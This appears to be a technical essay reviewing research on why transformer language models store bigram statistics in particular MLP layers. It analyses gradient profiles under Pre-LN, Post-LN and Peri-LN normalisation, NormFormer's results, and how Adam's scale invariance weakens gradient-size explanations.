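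The best prediction gives half the probability to the noise token and half to the target. The noise token is the same in every sequence, so predicting it takes no context. The model has to look at what followed earlier triggers to find the target. A two-layer transformer learned the noise token within about five training steps, at first giving it a probability near 1, and learned to find the target much more slowly.

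To explain the order, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one attention sublayer and one linear feed-forward sublayer, both starting at zero. Let the margin be the noise token's score minus the highest score of any other token. With $N$ ordinary tokens, sequences of length $T$ and a noise probability of $\alpha$, their Theorem 1 gives each sublayer's margin after one gradient step on $m$ sequences. Without the constants, it says roughly:

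$$\Delta_{\text{FF}} \approx \eta_f\left[\alpha \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{m}}\,\right]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{attn}} \approx \eta_v\left[\frac{\alpha}{N} \pm \left(\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{TN}+\frac{1}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\ln N}{m}} + \frac{\ln N}{m}\right)\right]$$

In each line, the term before the ± is the signal and the rest is sampling error. The feed-forward sublayer reads only the last position, which always holds the trigger, so every sequence pushes the same weights in the same direction. Attention initially averages over the whole sequence, so each character makes up only about $1/N$ of the average. With 65 characters and $\alpha = 0.5$, the signal is 0.5 for the feed-forward sublayer and about 0.008 for attention.

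The feed-forward sublayer therefore gets a clear signal from a small batch, while attention needs on the order of $N$ sequences. Raising attention's learning rate can make up for its weaker signal but also magnifies the sampling error. This is a good reason to expect MLPs to store token-level statistics before attention does. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues trained small models for 100 steps to reproduce the Shakespeare bigram table, varying how they split a fixed number of weights between MLPs and attention. Models with a larger share in MLPs reached a lower loss.

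### An association stored in the second layer

Theorem 1 compares two sublayers at the same depth, so it doesn't favour an early MLP over a late one. In the two-layer transformer, the association between the trigger and the noise token was in the second MLP. When Chen and colleagues removed that MLP, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. When they removed the first MLP instead, the model predicted the noise token with high probability.

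The location of the association also depended on the model's design. Removing the first MLP suppressed the noise best when a linear layer replaced the second, and removing the second MLP worked when a linear layer replaced the first. When the model had no feed-forward sublayers, the association seemed to be in attention's value matrices.

These results count against a simple rule that token-level statistics go into the first MLP. Both MLPs could read the trigger and received error from the same loss, but training put the statistics in the second. One possible reason is that the second attention sublayer reads the first MLP's output, so a strong noise signal in that output could interfere with the search for the target. The second MLP's output goes only to the unembedding.

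However, the task is a poor model of a bigram table. Chen and colleagues train the model only on the prediction at the end of each sequence, where the current token is always the trigger, so the model never has to distinguish one current token from another. The second MLP raised the noise token's score for every input character, so it learned something closer to a general preference for one token than to a row of a bigram table. The equations for this transformer also contain no layer normalisation, so the experiment doesn't test an explanation that depends on where normalisation is placed.

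Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia 1B assigns "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" only 0.079. Chen and colleagues kept only the 25 dimensions, out of 2,048, that contribute most to the input matrix of the last layer's MLP. The probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300.

The last MLP therefore helps to produce "in the", although Chang and Bergen found a plurality of this model's bigram weights in the first MLP. Chen and colleagues chose the layer where the change worked best, so they didn't measure how much each layer contributes. A late MLP may add a general preference for common words to what the first MLP stores.

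### The bigram phase in real models

The same pattern appears in Pythia 1B's training. Chen and colleagues tracked its predictions for 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". From about step 10 to step 1,000, the model consistently predicted "the". The probability of "Mary" began to rise after about 500 steps, and exceeded that of both "John" and "the" after about 2,000.

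The model's early prediction of "the" after "to" has been interpreted as something it has learned about the word "to". In three Pythia models, "the" was also among the top predictions after 30 different prepositions by about step 10. But "the" is the most common word in English, so a model that has learned only overall token frequencies would predict it after any token. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing the model's predictions after "to" with both the overall token frequencies and the frequencies of tokens that follow "to".

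Four years before their mask search, Chang and Bergen trained four models on books and Wikipedia for *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). They measured how far each model's predictions were from the overall token frequencies (unigrams) and from the bigram distribution. All four models approached the unigram frequencies first, even when this made a prediction worse. For example, surprisal for the rare word "lollipop" rose above the level of a random guess.

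As a model's predictions approach unigram statistics, they also get somewhat closer to bigram statistics, since common tokens are common in both. But the models' predictions kept approaching bigram statistics after they had begun to move away from unigram statistics, so the models must have been using neighbouring tokens. Later the predictions moved away from bigram statistics as well.

Two of the four models were LSTMs, recurrent networks with no attention or MLP sublayers. A bigram phase is therefore not unique to transformers, and finding one in a transformer is only weak evidence about which layer is responsible. Its appearance in LSTMs is consistent with the derivation, which depends on the loss and the text but hardly on the network.

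In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) followed the sequence further in GPT-2. They trained GPT-2 small five times with different random starting weights and data orders, saving 222 checkpoints per run. One of these models is the retrained GPT-2 small in the mask search. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the generated passages contained "of the first".

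The models' surprisals were closest to unigram surprisals around step 1,000. The five runs were also most similar to each other at almost exactly this point, as one would expect if the text determines what the models learn first and the random starting weights matter little. The models' surprisals were then closest to those of 2-gram (bigram), 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. (An $n$-gram model predicts each token from the previous $n-1$ tokens.)

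Chang and colleagues also found that models learned predictions earlier when the preceding context was common. The factor $P(a)$ in the gradient predicts the direction of this effect, though the effect was small. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* extends the comparison with n-grams (n = 1 to 5) to a wider range of models and finds that they go through consistent phases.

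*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) gives less direct support. They tested models on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, checking whether each model gave the correct sentence of a pair a higher probability. They then compared which kinds were easy for a small GPT-2 and for simpler models. GPT-2 strongly resembled a unigram model at first, but the resemblance quickly faded, and from some point on it was closer to a bigram model than to the other $n$-gram models they tried.

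Early in training, however, GPT-2's grammar scores most resembled those of a model that averages all the preceding words regardless of order, which seems to contradict a phase based on the current token alone. Surprisal and divergence are better evidence for the order of learning, because grammar scores measure next-token predictions only indirectly. For example, a unigram model, which has no information about grammar, gets seven of the 67 contrasts entirely right and eight entirely wrong.

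The bigram subnetworks of Pythia 1B peak around step 4,000 of 143,000, so gradients from early training are more relevant to where these subnetworks are located than gradients from a finished model.

### What changes under masked-token training

If next-token loss ties bigram statistics to the current token, training with a different loss should remove that link. BERT, for comparison, is trained to predict a selected 15% of the tokens in a text, and it can use the text on both sides of each one. A mask marker replaces 80% of the selected tokens, random tokens replace 10%, and the remaining 10% stay unchanged.

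The earlier derivation shows what such a model should learn from the current token alone. Where the current token is the mask marker, it is the same at every such position, so the best prediction is just the overall token frequencies. Where an ordinary token $a$ is visible, it may be either the original or a random replacement. If replacements come evenly from the whole vocabulary, the chance that $a$ is the original is:

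$$\frac{P(a)}{P(a) + 1/V}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token that makes up 0.1% of the text and is visible at a scored position has a 0.98 probability of being the original, so the best guess from a visible token is usually the token itself. Masked-token loss never rewards a model for predicting "Obama" as the next token at the position of "Barack".

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) compared the two objectives and translation using the same architecture, data and starting weights. To estimate how much information each layer's vectors carry about the current token, they collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, grouped the vectors into 10,000 clusters and checked how well a vector's cluster predicted its token.

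In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. In the masked-token model, information about the current token also fell at first, but it recovered in the top two layers. The recovery makes sense because this model has to output the token at the current position, while a next-token model can discard that information once it no longer needs it. The translation model, which makes no prediction at that position, lost only a little information about the current token. Changing the objective altered the vectors much more than changing the random starting weights did.

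These results show that the training objective affects what happens to the current token as it passes through the layers. They don't show which step turns it into a prediction. If a layer only rotated every token's vector towards the output, as Chang and Bergen observed in the first layer, the vectors would still identify the token just as well, and this kind of measurement would show no change.

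BERT nevertheless goes through a bigram phase. Chang and Bergen (2021) included it among the four models they tested, and they compared the bidirectional models with a bigram distribution based on the neighbours on both sides. They argue that transformers have "no architectural reason" to favour adjacent tokens, since positions are represented only by vectors that start out random. That is true of BERT, which has to learn to find a masked token's neighbours through attention. It is less convincing for GPT-2, because the token before the one to be predicted is the current token, whose embedding is already in the residual stream.

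So masked-token training also teaches which tokens go together, but the model has to use attention first. To test whether next-token loss is why the sparse masks concentrate in the first MLP, researchers could run Chang and Bergen's search, with the same next-token target, on a model that has had only masked-token training. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick have already used the method on a small BERT to find weights for subject-verb agreement, so it is practical for such models. If the sparse masks were still concentrated in the first MLP, the cause, rather than next-token training, would have to be the architecture or the search itself.

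## Why early layers receive larger gradients when normalisation comes first

Every sublayer receives a gradient directly from the prediction error, and every sublayer except the last also receives contributions back through the later ones. In Pre-LN models these extra contributions build up towards the input, so early layers receive larger gradients than late ones. GPT-2 and Pythia are both Pre-LN models, so the effect could be present in every model that Chang and Bergen searched.

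For a model with random weights, a short calculation gives the shape of this build-up. The size of the build-up depends on how large the initial weights and embeddings are.

### Following the error backwards

Number the sublayers from 1 to $K$. A 12-layer model has $K = 24$, with attention at the odd numbers and MLPs at the even ones. Let $x_k$ be the residual stream after sublayer $k$, and let $v_k$ be its variance, which here means the average squared size of its entries. With $F_k$ for sublayer $k$, the Pre-LN update is:

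$$x_k = x_{k-1} + F_k(\text{LN}(x_{k-1}))$$

The normalised input always has a variance of 1. If all sublayers start with similar random weights, their outputs therefore have about the same variance, $s$. A random output is also unrelated to what is already in the stream, so the variances add:

$$v_k = v_{k-1} + s = v_0 + ks$$

The stream grows steadily with depth, although every sublayer reads an input of the same size.

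Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_k$, and let $G_k$ be its variance. The stream carries $x_{k-1}$ forward unchanged, so $g_{k-1}$ includes $g_k$ as one term. Sublayer $k$ also takes $x_{k-1}$ as input, which adds a second term, backpropagated through $F_k$ and the normalisation.

A random sublayer that turns inputs of variance 1 into outputs of variance $s$ also multiplies the variance of the returning signal by about $s$. The normalisation divides the stream by $\sqrt{v_{k-1}}$ on the way forward, and it divides the returning signal by the same amount, which reduces the signal's variance by a factor of $v_{k-1}$. Adding the two terms gives:

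$$G_{k-1} = G_k + \frac{s}{v_{k-1}}\,G_k = \left(1 + \frac{s}{v_{k-1}}\right)G_k = \frac{v_k}{v_{k-1}}\,G_k$$

Multiplying these factors from the top of the model down to sublayer $k$ cancels everything in between:

$$G_k = \frac{v_{k+1}}{v_k}\cdot\frac{v_{k+2}}{v_{k+1}}\cdots\frac{v_K}{v_{K-1}}\,G_K = \frac{v_K}{v_k}\,G_K$$

Early layers receive larger gradients because the residual stream is smaller there. An early sublayer's output makes up a larger share of the next sublayers' input than an output of the same size added later, when the stream is much larger.

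The gradient of an MLP's output matrix is the product of its hidden activations and $g_k$. Since every MLP receives a normalised input, the hidden activations are about the same size in every layer, so the size of the matrix's gradient scales with $\sqrt{G_k}$.

### A 12-layer example

Suppose $v_0$ and $s$ are both 1. The first MLP is sublayer 2, where the stream's variance is 3, and the last is sublayer 24, where it is 25. The first MLP's gradient is then $\sqrt{25/3} \approx 2.9$ times the last one's.

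If the sublayers start with much smaller outputs, say $s = 1/24$, the stream's variance doubles over the whole model and the ratio falls to about 1.4. If instead the embeddings are so small that $v_0$ is negligible next to $s$, the ratio is $\sqrt{24/2} \approx 3.5$. The table gives gradient sizes relative to the last MLP in all three cases.

| MLP in layer | $v_0 = 1$, $s = 1$ | $v_0 = 1$, $s = 1/24$ | $v_0$ negligible |
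|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The profile depends on $s$ and $v_0$ only through their ratio, so making the sublayers' outputs smaller doesn't flatten it if the embeddings shrink in proportion. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine how steep the profile is.

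Where the bigram weights end up depends as much on the drop in gradient from the first MLP to the second as on the overall decline across layers. The second MLP's gradient is 23% smaller than the first's when $s = 1$ but only 4% smaller when $s = 1/24$, a difference that would hardly make the first MLP stand out.

Running attention and the MLP in parallel, as Pythia does, leaves the ratios in the table unchanged because the two sublayers together still add $2s$ to the stream. In a sequential model, the error signal is slightly stronger at the first attention sublayer than at the first MLP (3.5 versus 2.9 times the signal at the last MLP). The larger gradients therefore favour the first layer as a whole, not its MLP in particular.

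In this calculation, the direct route along the stream gives every MLP the same signal, $g_K$. When $s = 1$, this makes up only 12% (3/25) of the variance of the first MLP's signal. The other 88% comes back through later sublayers, whose weights are still random. The first MLP's direct effect on the next-token scores is no greater than the last MLP's. Its gradient is larger because it also affects what the later layers compute.

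The final normalisation of a Pre-LN model adds one more step. It divides the variance of the returning signal by $v_K$. If $G_{\text{out}}$ is the variance before that division, then $G_K = G_{\text{out}}/v_K$, and:

$$G_k = \frac{G_{\text{out}}}{v_k}$$

The total depth no longer appears in the expression. If $s$ stays the same, adding layers on top of a model does not change the first MLP's gradient, and the added layers have smaller gradients. It is therefore just as accurate to say that later layers receive smaller gradients as to say that early layers receive larger ones.

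### A theorem about the last layer

The main theorem of Xiong and colleagues compares Post-LN and Pre-LN at initialisation, but it covers only the last layer. For a model with $L$ layers and a stream of $d$ dimensions, it gives these upper bounds on the gradient of the last MLP's output matrix, up to a constant factor:

$$\text{Post-LN:}\;\; d\sqrt{\ln d} \qquad\qquad \text{Pre-LN:}\;\; d\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{L}}$$

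The $1/\sqrt{L}$ in the Pre-LN bound agrees with the formula above, because the variance of the final stream is roughly proportional to $L$. Xiong and colleagues also saw the last layer's gradient shrink as Pre-LN translation models got deeper, from 6 to 14 layers in both the encoder and the decoder. In Post-LN models of every size, it stayed at around 1.6.

They are much less definite about other layers. In what they call a preliminary analysis, they conclude that the Pre-LN gradient "will be likely to stay the same for any layer". They reason that the residual stream is large in the upper layers, so each layer multiplies the gradient passing back through it by a factor close to 1.

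But the product of many such factors can be far from 1. If the stream's variance is proportional to the layer number, the gradient grows by about 5% going back from layer 100 to layer 90, and tenfold going back from layer 100 to layer 1. The appendix limits its claim to layers far from the input, so the claim doesn't apply to the first MLP.

"On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture" also proves that, after $l$ layers, the expected squared length of a Pre-LN stream is between $(1 + l/2)d$ and $(1 + 3l/2)d$. In the paper's simplified model, each MLP adds ½ to the variance and attention adds between 0 and 1, depending on how similar the vectors at different positions are. If attention adds the same amount in every layer, then according to the formula, the first MLP of a 12-layer model should have a gradient 2.2 to 2.8 times the last one's.

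Xiong and colleagues nevertheless measured almost equal MLP gradients across the layers of a Pre-LN translation model. The model had only six layers each in its encoder and decoder, for which the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.6 to 2.0, so there was less difference between layers to detect. They also averaged each weight's gradient over many batches before computing the norm. This removes the part of the gradient that varies randomly from batch to batch, which may be distributed differently across layers.

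### Hyperbolic growth, and the role of attention

*Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) works out the whole profile, with formulas for how each component of a transformer changes the variance of the signals passing forwards and backwards through it. For an MLP with random weights, the forward and backward factors are identical, as the calculation above assumed.

Attention is more complicated because it averages over positions. If the vectors at different positions are similar, their average is about as large as each of them, but if they are unrelated, they partly cancel. The same is true of gradients in the backward pass, though the gradients may be more or less correlated across positions than the vectors are.

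Let $r_x$ be the correlation between the stream's vectors at different positions, and $r_g$ the correlation between their gradients. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ measure the strength of the attention and MLP weights, a layer adds $C_1 r_x + C_2$ to the variance of the stream, while the factor for the returning signal contains $C_1 r_g + C_2$. For layer $n$ of $N$, and with both correlations constant, this leads to:

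$$G_n \approx \left(\frac{N}{n}\right)^{c} G_N, \qquad c = \frac{C_1 r_g + C_2}{C_1 r_x + C_2}$$

When $c$ is 1, the gradient variance is proportional to $N/n$, which Kedia and colleagues call hyperbolic growth. Squaring the last column of the table gives the same growth. They argue that the embeddings' variance is negligible in wide models with Xavier initialisation, a common scheme that sets the variance of each matrix's random weights from its dimensions. With this scheme and 10% dropout, $C_1$ is 2.2, $C_2$ is 0.4, and the correlations settle at about 0.88 for the stream and 0.87 for the gradients, which makes $c$ about 0.99.

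Putting normalisation first makes gradients grow towards the input, but the rate depends on how similar the positions are to each other. If their correlations could take any value between 0 and 1, $c$ could be anywhere from 0.15 to 6.5, and the first layer's gradient in a 12-layer model might be anywhere from 1.2 to more than 3,000 times the last layer's.

The formulas match real networks well. Kedia and colleagues tested them on a 192-layer model with random weights and real text. At that depth, hyperbolic growth implies a gradient about 14 times as large in the first layer as in the last. The predicted sizes of the forward and backward signals had a median error of 5.2%, and errors stayed within 10% for models with 1 to 768 layers. In separate simulations of single components, the formulas were least accurate for the backward pass through attention, with errors above 44% in the worst 1%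 of cases.

The pattern also seems to persist through training. In a 64-layer Pre-LN model with 30 billion parameters, the gradient variance still followed the hyperbolic curve closely after 150,000 steps. In a 48-layer model, the stream's variance still grew linearly with depth after 100,000 steps.

This is better evidence for a gradient slope than the analysis by Xiong and colleagues, but it has two gaps for the first MLP. The theory describes gradients with respect to the residual stream at individual positions, while the gradient of a weight is an average over positions. If the contributions from different positions agree more in some layers than in others, the weight gradients will vary across layers differently from the stream gradients. The derivation also drops terms that are small only when $n$ is large, so it is least reliable in the first few layers.

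The growth of the stream also affects the forward pass. In the example with $s = 1$, the first MLP's output makes up a third of the stream's variance just after the MLP adds it, while the last MLP's output makes up only 4%. Kedia and colleagues suggest this is why other researchers could remove deeper layers of Llama 2 70B, almost half of the total, with little loss in question answering.

Their remedy is to scale both parts of each addition:

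$$x \leftarrow \lambda x + \beta F(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad \lambda^2 + \beta^2 = 1$$

If the initial weights also give every output a variance of 1, the stream's variance stays at 1. The gradient variance is then multiplied by about $\lambda^2 + \beta^2$, which is also 1, at each step back through the network. With $\beta^2 = 1/N$, the gradients were still level across layers after 50,000 training steps. Pre-LN models can therefore have a flat gradient profile, and the slope in ordinary ones comes from the growth in the stream's variance.

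### Why Post-LN can have the opposite profile

In a Post-LN model, adding a sublayer output of variance $s$ raises the stream's variance from 1 to $1 + s$, and the normalisation that follows returns it to 1. In the backward pass, the normalisation divides the gradient variance by $1 + s$, while the skip connection and the sublayer together multiply it by $1 + s$. For a random MLP, these effects cancel.

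For attention they cancel only if the gradients at different positions are as similar as the vectors. The formulas of Kedia and colleagues give this factor for each layer:

$$\frac{1 + C_1 r_g}{1 + C_1 r_x}$$

The Post-LN factor doesn't approach 1 with depth as the Pre-LN factor does, because the residual stream doesn't grow. Even a small difference from 1 compounds across layers. Over 11 layers, a factor of 0.9 reduces the gradient variance to 31%, while a factor of 1.1 nearly triples it. Post-LN gradients can therefore shrink or grow as they propagate back towards the input.

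When normalisation comes after the residual addition, Xiong and colleagues expected gradients to shrink towards the early layers, and they measured this decline. They attribute it to a factor of $(2/3)^{(L-l)/2}$ from the normalisation, which is about 0.11 for the first of 12 layers. But that factor counts only the division in the normalisation, and the residual additions in the same product make the gradient larger again. The decline more likely occurs because gradients at different positions are less alike than the vectors at those positions.

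### What NormFormer measured

In *NormFormer*, which Chang and Bergen cite, Shleifer and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters and recorded the gradients of the second MLP matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, at the beginning of training. They reported the average L1 norm (the sum of the gradients' absolute values) for the first two layers, one middle layer and the last two.

In the Pre-LN model, the early layers' gradients were significantly larger than the later layers'. In the Post-LN model, the later layers had larger gradients, and the early layers' gradients soon almost vanished. These are weight gradients in a language model during training, so they bear more directly on Chang and Bergen's explanation than a theory of random networks does. Shleifer and colleagues plot the gradient norms but don't give a ratio to compare with the predicted 2.9.

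They saw the mismatch as a problem for training and designed NormFormer to reduce it. It adds three operations to each Pre-LN layer:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{LN}\big(\text{HeadScale}(\text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x)))\big)$$

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{LN}\big(g(\text{LN}(x)W_{\text{in}})\big)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

HeadScale multiplies each attention head's output by a learned number. One new normalisation comes after attention, and the other comes between the MLP's two matrices.

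The normalisation inside the MLP acts most directly on the gradients of $W_{\text{out}}$, which are proportional to the hidden activations. The model learned smaller scales ($\gamma$) for this normalisation in the early layers, reducing the activations and bringing the gradients closer to those of the later layers.

The learned scales in the normalisation after attention were below 1 in every layer. The HeadScale values varied widely and had no relationship with depth. Shleifer and colleagues think these values give more weight to heads that happened to start with good random weights.

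Between steps 950 and 1,000, NormFormer's attention gradients were smaller than the baseline's in every layer, and only the MLP gradients in later layers were larger. NormFormer therefore narrows the gap between early and later layers by reducing gradients in early layers and increasing MLP gradients in later ones, but it also changes the balance between attention and MLP gradients.

NormFormer improved perplexity at every size tested. The comparisons below give both designs the same computing time, so NormFormer took 3% to 6% fewer steps. The last column adds residual scaling, an optional fourth operation in which the model learns a weight for each dimension of the existing stream.

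| Parameters | Pre-LN | NormFormer | With residual scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 21.09 | 20.34 | 20.11 |
| 355 million | 14.85 | 14.54 | 14.52 |
| 1.3 billion | 12.21 | 11.94 | no improvement |

NormFormer could also be trained at higher learning rates. At 2.7 billion parameters, the Pre-LN model failed to train at a learning rate of 0.0006, while NormFormer succeeded and reached a perplexity of 10.73. The Pre-LN model reached 10.99 at a lower rate with the same computing time. The reported savings in compute are less clear. According to the abstract, the 1.3-billion-parameter model matched the baseline's perplexity 24% faster, but according to the results section, it needed only 60% as much compute.

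Shleifer and colleagues removed the operations one at a time from a 125-million-parameter model to see which ones mattered. They used a different validation set, so the resulting perplexities aren't comparable with the ones above.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All four operations | 15.88 |
| Without the normalisation after attention | 15.92 |
| Without the normalisation inside the MLP | 16.14 |
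| Without residual scaling | 16.20 |
| Without HeadScale | 16.22 |
| Pre-LN baseline | 16.37 |

Removing HeadScale hurt performance the most, although its learned values are unrelated to depth. More even gradients are therefore unlikely to be the only reason NormFormer performs better, and the perplexity results are not evidence of how the gradient mismatch affects a model.

The experiments measure how stably and how well models train, so they support Chang and Bergen's premise about gradients but not the inference that larger gradients lead to bigram weights.

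### Normalising the outputs as well

Some newer models normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, gave this arrangement its name ("peri" means "around"):

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{LN}\big(F(\text{LN}(x))\big)$$

Their version also normalises the embeddings before the first layer. They list Google's Gemma 2 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 as open models that had already adopted the placement without much explanation. They tested OLMo 2's variant separately and got consistent results.

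Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens each, with five random seeds per design. At 1.5 billion parameters, the average evaluation loss was 3.18 for Peri-LN, 3.29 for Pre-LN and 5.38 for Post-LN. Peri-LN also had fewer gradient spikes, and its benchmark scores generally varied less from seed to seed.

Kim and colleagues then compared gradients across the 24 layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. In the Pre-LN model, gradients increased towards the input at initialisation, as the calculation predicts. In the Post-LN model, they decreased towards the input at the end of training. They describe the Peri-LN gradients as consistent across layers at both stages.

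The simple calculation predicts that Peri-LN gradients at initialisation are larger in earlier layers. Normalising the outputs and embeddings sets both $s$ and $v_0$ to 1, as in the first column of the table. In a 24-layer model, the first MLP's gradient should then be $\sqrt{49/3} \approx 4.0$ times the last one's, only a little less than the 4.9 for a Pre-LN model with negligible embeddings.

One possible explanation is that the two designs differ more in absolute gradient size than in slope. No layer of a Peri-LN model receives a gradient signal larger than $G_{\text{out}}$ at the start of training, because $G_k = G_{\text{out}}/v_k$ and the stream's variance is never below 1. A Pre-LN model with small embeddings can have a variance far below 1 in its first layers, so gradients there can be very large. Plotted on the same scale as those gradients, a moderate Peri-LN slope would look almost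 flat. Another possibility is that the assumptions about attention are wrong for these models.

Kim and colleagues offer a mathematical argument too, but like the theorem about Pre-LN and Post-LN from 2020 it covers only the last layer. In Peri-LN, their bound on the gradient of the last MLP's output matrix is proportional to:

$$\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the vector of hidden activations and $a$ is the MLP's output before normalisation. If the activations double, the output roughly doubles too, and the bound stays the same. The corresponding Pre-LN gradient is proportional to the activations alone, so it can grow without limit. However, the Pre-LN proof leaves out these models' final normalisation. Including it would divide the gradient by the length of the whole stream, so the contrast is weaker in real models than in the proof.

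Their measurements of the stream challenge the calculation more seriously. At initialisation, the variance of the Pre-LN stream grew roughly linearly with depth, as the theory predicts. Once training began, it grew exponentially with depth, because the model learned to produce larger outputs and nothing in a Pre-LN layer limits them. Kedia and colleagues, however, had found linear growth in a trained model. The two groups used different models and training settings, and neither result explains the other.

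The formula for $G_k$ is unreliable if growth becomes exponential. It would give the first layers enormously larger gradients than the last, but it assumes that all sublayers add the same variance and that their outputs are unrelated to the stream, and neither is true of trained sublayers. Kim and colleagues already saw the change in growth after 6.3 billion tokens, about 3,000 steps at their batch size. The bigram subnetworks of Pythia 1B are still improving at step 3,000, so a gradient profile that holds for random weights may apply only to the first part of the subnetworks' formation.

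## Whether gradient size decides where the statistics are stored

Chang and Bergen's suggestion requires that early layers receive larger gradients and that larger gradients lead a model to store bigram statistics in those layers. Measurements of Pre-LN models support the first claim, but nobody has tested the second. Developers train nearly all large language models, including Pythia, with Adam or a close variant, which divides each weight's step by the usual size of that weight's gradients. This makes the second claim harder to believe than it would be under plain gradient descent, where a weight with three times the gradient moves three times as far.

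### What Adam does with a larger gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, often 0.9 and 0.999, determine how slowly the averages forget old gradients. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them at step $t$ by dividing $m$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v$ by $1-\beta_2^t$. With the corrected values $\hat m$ and $\hat v$, the update is:

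$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$, often $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Now suppose that every gradient in a layer is $c$ times as large throughout training. Then $\hat m$ is $c$ times as large and $\hat v$ is $c^2$ times as large. If we ignore $\epsilon$, the factor cancels:

$$\frac{c\,\hat m}{\sqrt{c^2\,\hat v}} = \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

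Kingma and Ba pointed this out when they introduced the method in *Adam* (2014). *Unit Scaling* (2023) gives a more general version, in which each weight can have its own factor. The first layer's gradients could therefore be three times as large as the last layer's, and Adam would take the same steps as if they were equal.

For example, suppose two weights have steady gradients of 0.00002 and 0.00006. Plain gradient descent moves the second weight three times as far as the first. With a learning rate of 0.001, Adam moves them by 0.0009995 and 0.0009998. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) compares these rules with a third optimiser, Adafactor, whose steps are proportional to the size of the weights and also do not depend on the size of the gradient.

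The factor cancels only if it stays constant over time, but gradient sizes can change during training. Suppose a layer's gradients suddenly shrink to a tenth of their size. The average gradient adjusts within a few dozen steps, but with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ the average square takes thousands. After 100 steps, the layer moves at about 11% of the learning rate, and after 1,000 steps at about 16%. A layer therefore slows down temporarily if its gradients shrink early in training and speeds up temporarily if they grow. This effect depends on how a layer's gradients change over time, not on how large they are compared with another layer's.

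### Unbalanced gradients in practice

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, tested whether such an optimiser evens out learning in real models. They trained translation models with RAdam, a variant of Adam, and compared the size of each attention matrix's gradient with how far the matrix moved over each pass through the data. In Pre-LN models with 12 and 18 layers, the gradients differed greatly in size, but the matrices moved similar distances. They think this is why plain gradient descent trains transformers badly and Adam trains them well.

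The measurements cover only attention matrices, and much of the unevenness was between matrices whose output passes through the softmax and those whose output doesn't. But Adam applies the same rule to every weight, so there is no obvious reason for MLPs to behave differently. The distances also cover whole passes through the data, so the evening-out isn't limited to single steps.

Liu and colleagues studied why Post-LN models often fail to train. Across 15 combinations of optimiser settings, Pre-LN converged every time, while Post-LN diverged in seven. Many researchers had blamed gradients that shrink towards the early layers. To test this, Liu and colleagues combined a Post-LN encoder with a Pre-LN decoder, which removes the shrinkage, and the 18-layer model still diverged.

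They also built a model that trains successfully even though its gradients still shrink. Their method, Admin, gives the existing stream more weight relative to each sublayer's output at the start of training. An 18-layer Post-LN model with Admin scored 29.03 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 28.38 for Pre-LN, which doesn't have the shrinkage. If small gradients had kept the early decoder layers from learning much, the Admin model would probably not have scored higher, though the scores don't show what those layers learned.

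They attribute the failures to Post-LN amplifying small changes in the weights. Each Post-LN layer depends heavily on its own sublayers' outputs, so an ordinary update can greatly change the final output.

### Whether gradients vanish in Post-LN models

Post-LN models could separate gradient size from depth. If their later layers receive the larger gradients, as Shleifer and colleagues measured, then the gradient explanation predicts that bigram statistics should move to later layers. Liu and colleagues, however, proved that gradients do not vanish through Post-LN encoders. With random weights, and with $g_k$ again standing for the gradient at sublayer $k$'s output, their Theorem 1 gives:

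$$\text{Var}[g_{k-1}] \ge \text{Var}[g_k]$$

So early layers should receive gradients at least as large as later ones. In a translation model, the encoder processes the original sentence and the decoder writes the translation. Each decoder layer has an extra attention sublayer that reads the encoder's output. Liu and colleagues found shrinking gradients only in Post-LN decoders, and most of the shrinkage occurred across that sublayer. A GPT-style language model lacks this sublayer and is closer to an encoder in this respect, yet Shleifer and colleagues found much smaller gradients in the early layers of a 12-layer Post-LN language model.

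Both findings can be right because they concern different quantities at different times. The theorem covers the gradient at a sublayer's output before training. Shleifer and colleagues recorded weight gradients during early training, when the early layers' gradients became much smaller. The early layers' weight gradients could also be small because contributions from different positions cancel.

The proof also assumes that attention enlarges the backward signal as much as the forward one, which the formulas of Kedia and colleagues don't guarantee.

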